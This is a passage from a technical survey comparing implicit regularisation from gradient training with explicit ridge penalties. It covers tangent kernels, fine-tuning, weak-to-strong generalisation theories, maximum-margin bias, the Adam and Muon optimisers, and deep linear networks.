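Without a penalty, the kernel beat two of the three finite networks. Much of its advantage over the fully connected network arose because random initial weights add noise to a finite network's predictions. Averaging the predictions of 64 separately trained fully connected networks raised accuracy to about 58 per cent, the same as the kernel's. Averaging also raised the pooled network's accuracy to about 85 per cent, further above its kernel's.

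Adding a ridge term to the kernel had nearly the same effect as stopping gradient descent early, and the matching ridge was again inversely proportional to training time. But Lee and colleagues found that an L2 penalty on the weights of the finite networks breaks the correspondence with the kernel, even when the networks are wide, because the kernel's ridge penalises distance from the initial weights, not from zero.

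In a deep network, an L2 penalty on the weights has a very different effect from a penalty on their distance from their initial values. If the L2 penalty shrinks every weight of an eight-layer ReLU network without biases by 10 per cent, the output falls to 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent, of its former size and the tangent kernel falls to 0.9¹⁴, or 23 per cent. The distance penalty would resist this change. Large learning rates also break the correspondence with kernel ridge regression. Above a critical learning rate, training diverges for the linearised network, but the real network can move to a flatter region of the loss and continue training.

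Lee and colleagues also tested the kernel that results from training only the last layer of an infinitely wide network. It usually did at least as well as the tangent kernel, which includes the gradients of every layer, so training the inner layers brought little or no benefit in the lazy regime.

### What the linearised model leaves out

Simon and colleagues consider linearised networks useful because they link architecture to implicit regularisation, predict average test error, and reproduce both double descent and the regular improvement of models with more data. They name two main shortcomings. Linearised networks do not learn features, so they often overestimate the amount of data needed. Training them is also a simple convex problem, without the optimisation difficulties that real networks face.

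The parity function, which indicates whether the number of ones in a string of d bits is odd or even, shows how pessimistic a kernel prediction can be. The tangent kernel of a fully connected network treats all rotations of the input alike, and it divides its n units of learning among a huge number of patterns no harder than parity. For 21 bits, *The Eigenlearning Framework* gives a minimum of about 524,000 examples to bring the mean squared error below a quarter of its starting value, and this minimum doubles with every added bit. The bound applies to every kernel that treats rotations alike, with any ridge, but not to networks that change their features.

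### Fine-tuning as nearly linear training

A pretrained network already has useful features, so fine-tuning may need only a small change in the weights. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, kernel regression on the gradient features of a pretrained ResNet-18 had a test error of 6.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.3 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning and 14.0 per cent for a linear model on the last layer's activations. On Food-101, with a ResNet-101, the errors were 21.3, 15.3 and 33.7 per cent, in the same order. The choice of fixed features therefore matters. Moniri and Hassani found that updating the features of a language model beat training a final linear layer, but a kernel model with gradient features might beat it too.

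Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the kernel model on RoBERTa-base, a language model that fills in missing words. They used 14 text-classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They turned each task into a missing-word problem, for example by adding "It was" and a blank to a review and comparing the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". These are some of the test accuracies, in per cent, with 64 examples per class and SGD:

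| Task | Fine-tuning | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

The kernel consistently reached at least 90 per cent of the fine-tuned accuracy on 12 tasks. A kernel can match the accuracy without describing the training, so Malladi and colleagues also tested whether the linearised model accounted for the improvement from fine-tuning and whether the kernel stayed similar during it. Eight tasks consistently passed all the tests. The thresholds were lenient, since a linearised model passed if it recovered half of the improvement.

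When they attached a new classification layer instead of using the missing-word format, the gap between fine-tuning and the kernel grew to as much as 16 points on tasks where it had been 3. Their explanation is that a good prompt makes the task a special case of what the model already does, so its initial error is small and the weights need to move only a little. This agrees with the ratio of Chizat and colleagues, which is proportional to the distance between the initial outputs and the labels. The kernel did worst on tasks with unnatural prompts, such as TREC, where the prompt was just a colon.

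Malladi and colleagues studied one fairly small model on small classification datasets, so their results may not extend to long fine-tuning runs or to models that generate text. For generated text, the main evidence comes from Ren and Sutherland's paper on the learning dynamics of fine-tuning, whose analysis also forms part of *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025). They approximate the change that one training step on a prompt x makes to the model's probabilities for another prompt x′ as the product of the step size, the error on x, the current tangent kernel between x and x′, and a factor that converts raw outputs into log-probabilities. In the version in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), the approximation error is proportional to the square of the step size.

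This formula holds for any sufficiently small step, even if the kernel changes completely over thousands of steps. Kernel regression describes the final model only if the kernel also keeps its form. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland confirmed a weaker condition for language models, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

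For squared loss, the ridge model would almost hold if the kernel changed in scale but kept its proportions. If the kernel doubles in scale, training follows the same path at twice the speed, and the matching ridge is half as large. A ridge fitted at one stage of fine-tuning would then be wrong at another, even though kernel regression would still describe the path.

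## Weak-to-strong generalisation: a theory built on ridge regression

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a strong model, fine-tuned on labels produced by a weaker model, outperforms the weaker one. OpenAI researchers reported it for language models in 2023. Many later theories replace the two networks with two regressions, fit the second to the first's predictions, and use a ridge penalty to represent how the networks trained.

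### The 2023 experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the human supervisor. Each test had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the teacher, on correct labels and used it to label a fresh set of examples.
2. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
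3. They fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling.

Their measure, the performance gap recovered, is the student's gain over the teacher divided by the ceiling's gain over the teacher. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the ceiling 90 and the student 75, the student has recovered half the gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. On 22 language classification datasets, students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from about zero with the smallest teachers to over 40 per cent when teacher and student were close in size. It was only about 10 per cent for reward modelling, the task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

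A student that fitted unlimited teacher labels perfectly would reproduce the teacher and recover none of the gap, so the length of training matters. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on the correct labels often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Burns and colleagues needed the correct labels to find that moment, so this is not a usable method.

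Larger students also copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, even without early stopping. This suggests that what a student learned in pretraining matters as well as how long it trains.

### A ridge teacher and a ridge student

In the basic version of the model by Moniri and Hassani, teacher and student use the same fixed features:

1. Each input x is a list of d independent standard normal features, and its label is w*·x plus noise of variance σ². The true coefficient vector w* has length about 1.
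2. The teacher fits n labelled examples by ridge regression with penalty λ_T on the mean squared error, which gives coefficients w_T.
3. The teacher labels fresh inputs with its predictions w_T·x.
4. The student fits these labels by ridge regression with its own penalty λ_S, which gives w_S.

The best teacher penalty is σ²d/n. Moniri and Hassani proved that a student cannot beat a teacher with this penalty or a larger one. If the teacher's penalty is smaller and the student has more examples than features, every positive student penalty λ_S below some threshold gives the student a lower test error than the teacher.

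The reason is easiest to see when the student has unlimited teacher-labelled inputs, because its solution is then w_S = w_T/(1 + λ_S), a scaled-down copy of the teacher. Shrinking w_T slightly brings it closer to w* exactly when ‖w_T‖² is larger than w_T·w*. On average, the difference ‖w_T‖² − w_T·w* is a positive multiple of σ²d/n − λ_T, so shrinking helps only if the teacher was under-regularised, meaning λ_T < σ²d/n.

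With 500 features, 2,000 examples and σ = 1, the best teacher penalty is 0.25. An unpenalised teacher has an excess risk of 0.333, and a teacher with the best penalty has 0.236. A student with λ_S = 1/3 multiplies the unpenalised teacher's coefficients by 0.75, which lowers the excess risk to 0.250. The student therefore closes most of the gap between the two teachers but does not beat the one with the best penalty.

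Early stopping would do the same here. All directions have the same variance, so gradient flow stopped at t = 1.39 also multiplies every coefficient by 0.75.

A student trained on fewer examples than it has features loses part of what the teacher learned. It can then outperform the teacher only if its ridge penalty is neither too small nor too large, and for some under-regularised teachers no penalty achieves this.

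This mechanism is a weak explanation of the GPT-4 results, because it requires a badly tuned teacher and gives the student no advantage in features. Moniri and Hassani add two models that give the student this advantage. In the first, a weighted ridge penalty is lighter along a direction that the student learned in pretraining. If this direction is close enough to w*, the student can beat even an optimally tuned teacher. In the second, the teacher and student are two-layer networks that take one gradient step on their first-layer weights. The teacher learns only an easy component of the task, and the student learns it from the teacher's labels while keeping a hard component from pretraining. Too much training on those labels could make the student lose the hard component.

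### Can the student have a better scaling law?

A scaling law gives the rate at which test error falls as the number of examples grows. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when the student's error falls at a faster rate than the teacher's. Both models use random features and a ridge penalty. The eigenvalues and the target follow power laws with exponents a and r, defined as in the linear regression problems above.

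Noise adds about σ²k/n to the error of a ridge model that effectively fits k directions, so a student that fits fewer directions than its teacher leaves out the noise the teacher fitted in the directions the student doesn't fit.

When a = 2 and r = 1, a teacher with almost no penalty fits a number of directions proportional to n, so its error does not fall as n grows. For n = 100,000, a student with 100,000 fresh inputs and a penalty of 0.01 on the mean squared error fits about ten directions. Its error is about 10/100,000, which matches the fastest possible rate, n^(−4/5).

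Wu, Chen and colleagues reach these conclusions for general a and r:

- If the teacher's penalty and width are optimal, no student improves on its scaling law.
- If noise dominates the teacher's error and its settings are not optimal, a suitable student always improves on its scaling law.
- If the signal that the teacher missed dominates its error, improvement is sometimes possible, even with noise-free labels. The student must then be wider than the teacher, and r must be above 1/2.

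In the noise-dominated case, a student with unlimited teacher-labelled inputs can improve the scaling law only if it has fewer random features than the teacher. The "strong" model here is therefore the smaller one, whereas in the GPT-4 experiments it was the larger.

### Students without a penalty

Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, studied a student that finds the minimum-norm solution with no penalty. The best teacher for this student reduces the weak coefficients and exaggerates the strong ones to offset the effective ridge from the student's training data. Labels from this teacher, or from one that ignores the weakest features, can give a lower test error than the same number of correct labels. With power-law eigenvalues, however, the scaling exponent stays the same.

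Wu, Chen and colleagues contrast their result with that of Ildiz and colleagues and attribute the difference to regularisation and overparameterisation. But the benchmarks also differ. Ildiz and colleagues compare the student with a model trained on correct labels, while Wu, Chen and colleagues compare it with its teacher, which is easy to beat if badly tuned.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) uses the teacher as the benchmark and removes the penalty from both stages. Teacher and student are the same kind of linear model, both trained to convergence. The student still outperforms the teacher if the number of teacher-labelled examples is in the right range. It misses too much of the signal with too few examples and copies the teacher's noise with too many. Depending on the noise level and how fast the eigenvalues fall, this range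 can be one interval, two separate intervals or the whole overparameterised range. The paper cites similar evidence from language models, where Busbridge and colleagues found that adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study tasks in which a feature such as the background of a photograph usually goes with the label but does not determine it. The teacher's labelled data and the student's unlabelled data can contain different shares of atypical examples, and the student's gain tends to shrink as the difference grows. They argue that ridgeless regression is enough for their question because it is nearly optimal when features lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace, as theirs do. They agree that a penalty or early stopping becomes necessary if the features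 also vary slightly in many other directions.

This defence depends on having many more examples than dimensions. In the example with 500 features and 2,000 examples, the best penalty lowered the teacher's excess risk from 0.333 to 0.236, so ridgeless regression was not optimal. Exact low dimension is also a strong assumption for pretrained networks, since Wei and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of these networks' kernels fall slowly. Liu and colleagues expect a ridge penalty to leave their main findings unchanged, which is plausible because those findings concern a mismatch between two datasets.

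### Early stopping in place of the ridge

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) models early stopping directly. The teacher is a random-feature network trained to its optimum on unlimited data, so its error comes only from its limited width. A much wider student is trained on the teacher's outputs by gradient flow from zero. If it trains to convergence, it copies the teacher, including its errors.

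They also proved that the student's error cannot fall below the order of the square of the teacher's error. This limit holds for both early stopping and convex penalties such as ridge. It does not hold for a student that starts from a pretrained top layer, and fine-tuning usually starts from pretrained weights.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derive formulas that explain the square. The teacher's finite width acts as an effective ridge. Suppose the target lies in directions with the same eigenvalue and has total variance 1. If the teacher's error is ε, it splits into two parts:

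- ε² comes from the share ε of the target that the teacher fails to represent, and the student cannot recover it.
- ε(1 − ε) comes from wrong patterns, mostly in weaker directions. A student that stops early can avoid copying them.

For ReLU features and a target of this kind, stopping training at a suitable time reduces the student's error to order ε², assuming that the random features behave like Gaussian ones. The student may improve less on targets with several components, because one stopping time may not suit every component.

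A ridge student also benefits, but often by much less. Suppose ε = 0.01, the target's eigenvalue is 1 and all the wrong patterns have eigenvalue 0.01. With unlimited teacher labels and the best setting for each method, the results are:

| Model | Share of the target fitted | Share of the wrong patterns copied | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.990 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| Student with ridge penalty 0.022 | 0.969 | 0.31 | 0.0019 |
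| Student stopped at t = 7.5 | 0.989 | 0.07 | 0.00016 |

Both students beat the teacher, but the ridge model overstates the student's remaining error by a factor of about twelve. A penalty strong enough to suppress the wrong patterns also shrinks the target.

Wu, Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the best student and the best teacher have the same scaling exponent also depends on the ridge penalty. When a = r = 2, ridge regression cannot improve on n^(−4/5) at either stage. If the teacher had a very small penalty and the student had unlimited teacher labels, an early-stopped student could reach about n^(−8/9), the rate that early stopping achieves in ordinary linear regression. Wu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not directly capture early stopping and leave it to future work.

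Early stopping also matters in models closer to real networks. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) studies a linear convolutional teacher and a two-layer ReLU student that learns its own features. The paper proves that, with abundant data, a student stopped at the right time predicts the true label even for training examples that the teacher mislabelled. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) combines error bounds with language-model experiments and concludes that the student should not be trained excessively on weak labels.

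### A checklist for ridge-based theories

These four questions apply to any theory that uses ridge regression to explain a network:

1. **What does the ridge stand for?** It may represent weight decay, early stopping, limited data or limited width, and these change differently as the training set grows. In the GPT-4 experiments, the closest counterpart is the short fine-tuning run.
2. **Are the features fixed?** If they are, the theory cannot account for gains that come from changing them during training.
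3. **Does the result survive replacing the ridge with early stopping?** In a linear model, this means replacing the factor s/(s + λ) with 1 − e^(−ts) and repeating the calculation. Claims that a student can improve are more likely to survive than claims about how much it can improve, or that it cannot.
4. **Did anyone test it on real models?** Moniri and Hassani used simulated data with 500 features, and Wu, Chen and colleagues used simulated data and random features on MNIST. These tests confirm the formulas for regression but say little about fine-tuned networks. Liu and colleagues tested their predictions on real classification tasks with pretrained models.

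## Classification: growing weights and the maximum-margin solution

With squared loss, gradient descent on an overparameterised linear model ends at finite weights, which one can compare directly with a ridge solution. Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss or on cross-entropy, its version for more than two classes. For an input x with label y = +1 or −1, the logistic loss of a linear classifier w is

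log(1 + e^(−y w·x)).

The loss is small when the score w·x is large and has the right sign, but it is never zero. Training data are linearly separable if some w classifies every example correctly. Doubling such a w always lowers the loss on every example, so no finite w is a minimum, and gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit. Linearly independent inputs are always separable, so separability is the normal case for overparameterised linear models. A comparison with ridge therefore has to use either the direction w/‖w‖, which determines all the classifier's decisions, or the weights at a finite training time.

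### The maximum-margin direction

The decision boundary of a linear classifier is the set of inputs with score zero. A correctly classified example lies at distance y w·x/‖w‖ from this boundary, and the margin of the classifier is the smallest such distance in the training set. If we rescale w so that the smallest value of y w·x is 1, the margin is 1/‖w‖. The maximum-margin classifier therefore minimises ‖w‖² subject to y w·x ≥ 1 for every example. It is the counterpart of the minimum-norm solution in regression.

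Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to this direction from any starting point, if the step size is small enough. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each step adds a multiple of yx to the weights for every example. Once the scores are large, that multiple is proportional to e^(−y w·x).
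2. An example with a score of 20 then contributes about 22,000 times less than one with a score of 10. As the weights grow, almost all further growth comes from the examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors.
3. The direction of w therefore approaches a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. This is exactly the condition that identifies the solution of the minimum-norm problem above.

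The starting point drops out because the later growth outweighs it, whereas in least squares it affects the final solution.

Convergence is very slow. The gradient falls like 1/t, so the weights grow only like log t, and for almost every dataset the distance between w/‖w‖ and its limit shrinks like 1/log t. Take two examples with label +1, at (1, 1) and (1, −2). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0). Gradient flow on the exponential loss e^(−w·x), which behaves like the logistic loss at large scores, approaches w = (ln t + 0.64, −0.23):

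| Training time t | Training loss | Angle from the maximum-margin direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻³ | 1.75° |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.92° |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 0.47° |

Ridge has the same limit. Rosset and colleagues proved in 2004 that the minimiser of the logistic loss plus λ‖w‖² tends to the maximum-margin direction as λ goes to zero. As λ shrinks, the solution's norm B grows. The loss at norm B is roughly e^(−B × margin), so for large B the direction with the largest margin has the lowest loss. A fixed positive λ generally gives a different direction. In the two-example problem, the ridge solution with the same norm as gradient flow at t = 1,000 is 1.65° from the limit, so the two paths are within about 0.1° of each other while both are still more than 1° from the limit.

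In *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) showed that this agreement does not depend on the logistic loss. For linear classifiers and any convex loss that decreases strictly to zero, if either gradient descent or the regularisation path converges to a direction, the other converges to the same one. That direction need not have the maximum margin. If the loss falls like 1/z in the score z, an example with a score of 20 contributes a quarter as much to the gradient as one with a score of 10, so distant examples continue to affect the boundary. On some datasets with n examples, the resulting margin is only of order 1/√n.

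### The two paths at a finite training time

Real training stops long before the limit. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, compare the whole paths for every loss L that is convex and smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a bounded rate. Let w be the weights after t steps of size η from zero, and let u minimise L(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖² with λ = 1/(ηt). The proof combines two inequalities:

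1. Gradient descent with a small enough step satisfies L(w) + (λ/2)‖w − u‖² ≤ L(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖².
2. Because u minimises the penalised loss, L(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖² + (λ/2)‖w − u‖² ≤ L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖².
3. Adding them gives ‖w − u‖ ≤ ‖w‖/√2.

The norm of w is therefore between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of u, and the angle between w and u is at most 45 degrees. In the two-example problem at t = 1,000, the norms are 7.5 for gradient flow and 5.8 for ridge, and the angle is about a third of a degree. Paik and colleagues also show that, for any loss of this kind, L(w) + (λ/4)‖w‖² is at most the minimum of L(u) + λ‖u‖².

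For separable data, the angle between the paths tends to zero, but the distance between them need not. If the support vectors span the same space as all the training inputs, λ can be chosen for each t so that the distance also tends to zero. Wu and colleagues also give a dataset of two examples on which the distance grows without limit for every choice of λ.

Even when the two paths are close, their test errors can differ. Two linear classifiers 45 degrees apart disagree on a quarter of all inputs if the inputs are spread evenly over all directions. Even a small angle can matter if the inputs vary most in the direction in which the two weight vectors differ. Wu and colleagues showed that in least squares, where the path theorem also holds, ridge can have a much higher excess risk than gradient descent.

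### Early stopping against training to the limit

The maximum-margin direction is a poor target if the labels are noisy. In their work on logistic regression, Wu and colleagues assume normally distributed inputs and labels drawn at random with probabilities given by a true coefficient vector, so that even the best classifier makes errors. With at least as many feature directions as examples, the training data are still separable, and gradient descent eventually fits every wrong label. The consequences differ for three measures of quality:

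- The logistic loss on new inputs grows to infinity in the limit, because growing weights make every mistake more confident. With the best stopping time, the loss approaches its lowest possible value as the sample grows.
- The predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1 in the limit, although the true probabilities lie in between. With early stopping, they approach the true ones.
- The error rate ignores the norm of the weights, but it can suffer too. For problems with few relevant features and somewhat more than n log n feature directions, every classifier that fits all n training labels has an excess error of at least order 1/√(log n). To halve that bound, one has to raise n to its fourth power, for example from a thousand examples to a trillion. Early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many examples to reach a small excess error.

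In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, both test loss and test error were low at a suitable stopping time and rose once gradient descent began to fit all the labels.

The best stopping time depends on the unknown true coefficients, so these guarantees apply to training with a well-tuned stopping time. Wu and colleagues note that their upper bounds carry over easily to ridge with a suitable penalty. Ridge with a positive λ therefore models the benefit of stopping early, while the maximum-margin solution, or ridge with a vanishing λ, describes training that has gone on too long.

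With cleaner labels, long training need not raise the error rate. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without a penalty. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of the last layer doubled from 13.6 to 27.5 and the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, yet the validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent. The loss rose because the growing weights increased the loss on the images that were still misclassified. Stopping when the validation loss began to rise would have produced a less accurate classifier.

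### Homogeneous networks

A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive constant c multiplies its output by c^L for every input. A ReLU network without bias terms or skip connections is homogeneous, and its order is the number of layers. For example, doubling all the weights of a three-layer network of this kind multiplies its output by eight. The normalised margin is the smallest value of y f(x) in the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L, where y is the label, f(x) is the network's output and θ contains all the weights.

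Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, give the strongest support for the ridge analogy in deep networks. They show that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases again. In the limit, the direction of the weights is a stationary point of this problem:

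minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y f(x) ≥ 1 for every training example.

The objective is a ridge penalty on all the weights, although the training loss contains no such penalty. The theorem covers gradient flow on ReLU networks and gradient descent on networks whose output is a smooth function of the weights.

For smooth networks, the limit is also the maximum-margin solution of a linear model whose features are the gradients of the output at the final weights. This resembles the kernel description of very wide networks, except that the kernel depends on the final weights, so it isn't known before training.

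Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST to see whether the margin keeps growing in practice. At a constant learning rate, the normalised margin reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Ordinary training stops far short of the regime the theorem describes.

### Stationary points that are not optimal

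At a stationary point, no infinitesimal change improves the objective to first order. For a linear classifier the margin problem is convex, so such a point is the optimum. For a network, it may not even be a local optimum. Gradient descent therefore differs from a ridge penalty, because in homogeneous networks the global minimiser of the penalised loss does approach the largest normalised margin as the penalty shrinks to zero.

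*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two ReLU units and two training inputs, (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both labelled +1. Suppose the initial weights make one unit active on both inputs, with a positive outgoing weight, and the other active on neither. The inactive unit gets no gradient, so it never moves. The active unit has to fit both inputs, so it ends up pointing along (0, 1), where its score on each input is only a quarter of the length of its weight vector. An output of 1 on both inputs then requires a sum of squared weights of 8. If each unit fit one input, a sum of about 3.9 would be enough.

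The gap can be arbitrarily large. With inputs (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), the single active unit needs a sum of squared weights of 200, while two units need about 4. Such starting points occur with constant probability under standard random initialisation. Adding weight decay does not help, because it shrinks the inactive unit without turning it. Training with a small penalty can therefore miss the minimum of the objective that the ridge model assumes.

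Vardi and colleagues also found cases where the analogy holds. Gradient flow on fully connected linear networks of any depth reaches the global optimum. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the limit is at least a local optimum if every hidden unit has a nonzero input on every training example, but it may not be the global one.

### The preferred norm depends on the optimiser

Gradient descent favours a small sum of squares because it measures the length of a step by the sum of squares. Other optimisers use other measures. For a single example with features 1 and 2 and label +1, gradient descent on the logistic loss moves the weights along (1, 2). Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its size, so both weights grow at the same speed, along (1, 1). The two classifiers disagree on a new input (3, −2), which scores −1 with the direction (1, 2) and +1 with (1, 1).

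Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved in general that Adam, run on the full dataset with a shrinking learning rate, maximises the margin measured relative to the largest absolute weight instead of the Euclidean norm. With a suitable learning-rate schedule, the gap to that maximum shrinks roughly like t^(−1/3), much faster than the 1/log t rate for gradient descent.

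The proof leaves out a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If training continues indefinitely, the gradients fall far below this constant, so Adam no longer rescales each one individually and eventually maximises the ordinary margin. Zhang, Zou and Cao argue that practical training rarely runs that long, and their simulations with the constant included agreed with the theory that omits it.

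Batch size also affects which margin Adam maximises. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that Adam with one example per step maximises the ordinary margin on some datasets, but that in general the norm defining the margin depends on the data.

Muon is an optimiser for weight matrices that has become popular for training large language models. Its idealised form sets all the singular values of the gradient matrix to one, so each step moves equally far along every singular direction. According to Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, this form maximises the margin relative to the spectral norm, a result that *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) established for linear classifiers. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu compare it with gradient descent on a single training input, the diagonal matrix with entries 2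 and 1. Gradient descent gives the stronger feature twice the weight of the weaker one, while idealised Muon gives both the same weight.

The usual implementation approximates the idealised step with five rounds of a polynomial and adds a constant of 10⁻⁷ when it normalises the gradient. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu proved that this version ends up maximising the ordinary margin, like gradient descent. When the gradient is much smaller than the constant, the normalised gradient is close to zero, where the polynomial is almost linear, so the update is nearly a multiple of the gradient.

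| Optimiser on separable data | Norm relative to which it maximises the margin |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Ordinary norm |
| Adam, full dataset, no stability constant | Largest absolute weight |
| Adam with a stability constant, in the limit | Ordinary norm |
| Muon, idealised | Spectral norm |
| Muon as implemented, in the limit | Ordinary norm |
| Muon with five rounds and no constant | In general neither the ordinary nor the spectral norm |

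The results for the limit of long training give little support for using a squared-norm penalty to model networks trained with Adam or Muon. They apply only once the gradient falls below 10⁻⁷, which for inputs of length about one happens only when the training scores exceed about 16. For the default version of Muon without momentum, the theorem also requires a step size below about 10⁻⁹, far smaller than anyone uses. Before that stage, Adam and Muon give weak features more weight than gradient descent does, whereas a ridge penalty shrinks weak features the most. Language models never get close to that stage on most of their training text, because the next word is often uncertain and so the loss cannot approach zero.

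## Linear networks with several layers: sparsity and low rank

A linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices, with no nonlinear units between them. The product of these matrices is a single matrix, so the network can compute only linear functions. But its output is not linear in its weights, which changes both the solution that a ridge penalty on the weights selects and the solution that gradient training reaches. Linear networks therefore isolate the effect of depth from that of nonlinear units.

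### What a ridge penalty on the weights penalises

Take a linear regression that builds each coefficient from two weights, βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². The second weight makes negative coefficients possible. Now add a ridge penalty on the weights, λ times the sum of all the uᵢ² and vᵢ². Many pairs of weights give the same βᵢ, and the minimum of the penalised loss always uses the cheapest pair:

1. Write p = uᵢ² and q = vᵢ². Neither can be negative, their difference p − q is βᵢ, and the penalty on them is λ(p + q).
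2. Subtracting the same amount from p and q leaves βᵢ unchanged and lowers the sum. At the minimum, the smaller of the two is therefore zero.
3. A positive βᵢ then has p = βᵢ and q = 0, and a negative one has p = 0 and q = −βᵢ. In both cases p + q = |βᵢ|.

The penalised model therefore gives the same predictor as the lasso, which is linear regression with the penalty λ Σ|βᵢ|. Suppose that two uncorrelated features of variance 1 have least-squares coefficients 2 and 0.3, and that λ = 1 on the mean squared error. Ridge regression halves both coefficients, to 1 and 0.15. The ridge penalty on the network's weights instead subtracts 0.5 from each coefficient, stopping at zero, which gives 1.5 and 0.

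For a network with two weight matrices, W = BA, the same reasoning applies to the singular values of W. The sum of squared weights needed to produce a singular value σ is smallest when each layer contributes √σ, which gives a total of 2σ. The minimum ridge penalty on B and A is therefore 2λ times the nuclear norm of W, the sum of its singular values. With L layers, each layer contributes σ^(1/L), and the squares add up to Lσ^(2/L). *Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reviews this result and its consequences.

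The table gives these penalties, without the constant factor L, for a matrix with singular values 2 and 0 and a matrix with singular values 1 and 1.

| Layers | Penalty on a singular value σ | Matrix with singular values 2 and 0 | Matrix with singular values 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | σ | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | σ^(2/3) | 1.59 | 2 |
| 10 | σ^(1/5) | 1.15 | 2 |

With one layer, the penalty is lower for the matrix that spreads its size over two directions, but with three or more layers it is lower for the rank-one matrix. As the number of layers grows, every nonzero singular value adds nearly the same amount to the penalty whatever its size, so the penalty approaches the rank.

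### Gradient training of the diagonal model

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed the model βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² without any penalty. It is a diagonal linear network, meaning that its weight matrices have nonzero entries only on the diagonal. All weights start at the same value α, so every coefficient starts at zero. With squared loss and more features than examples, gradient flow works as follows:

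1. It changes uᵢ at a relative rate cᵢ and vᵢ at the relative rate −cᵢ. Here cᵢ is a sum of feature i over the training examples, with a weight on each example proportional to its current error.
2. Over the whole run this gives uᵢ = αe^(sᵢ/2) and vᵢ = αe^(−sᵢ/2), so βᵢ = 2α² sinh(sᵢ). Each sᵢ is again a weighted sum of feature i over the examples, with the same weights for every feature.
3. Solving for sᵢ gives sᵢ = arcsinh(βᵢ/(2α²)). In ordinary regression the coefficients themselves are weighted sums of this kind, and this condition identifies the exact fit with the smallest sum of squares. Here it identifies the exact fit with the smallest value of

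Q(β) = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

The last step works because the derivative of Q with respect to βᵢ is arcsinh(βᵢ/(2α²)). The function q is close to z²/4 for small z and grows like |z| ln|z| for large z. Therefore, if α² is much larger than the coefficients, gradient flow reaches the minimum-norm solution, as in lazy training. If α² is extremely small, it reaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is usually sparse. Between these limits, Q changes gradually from one penalty to the other.

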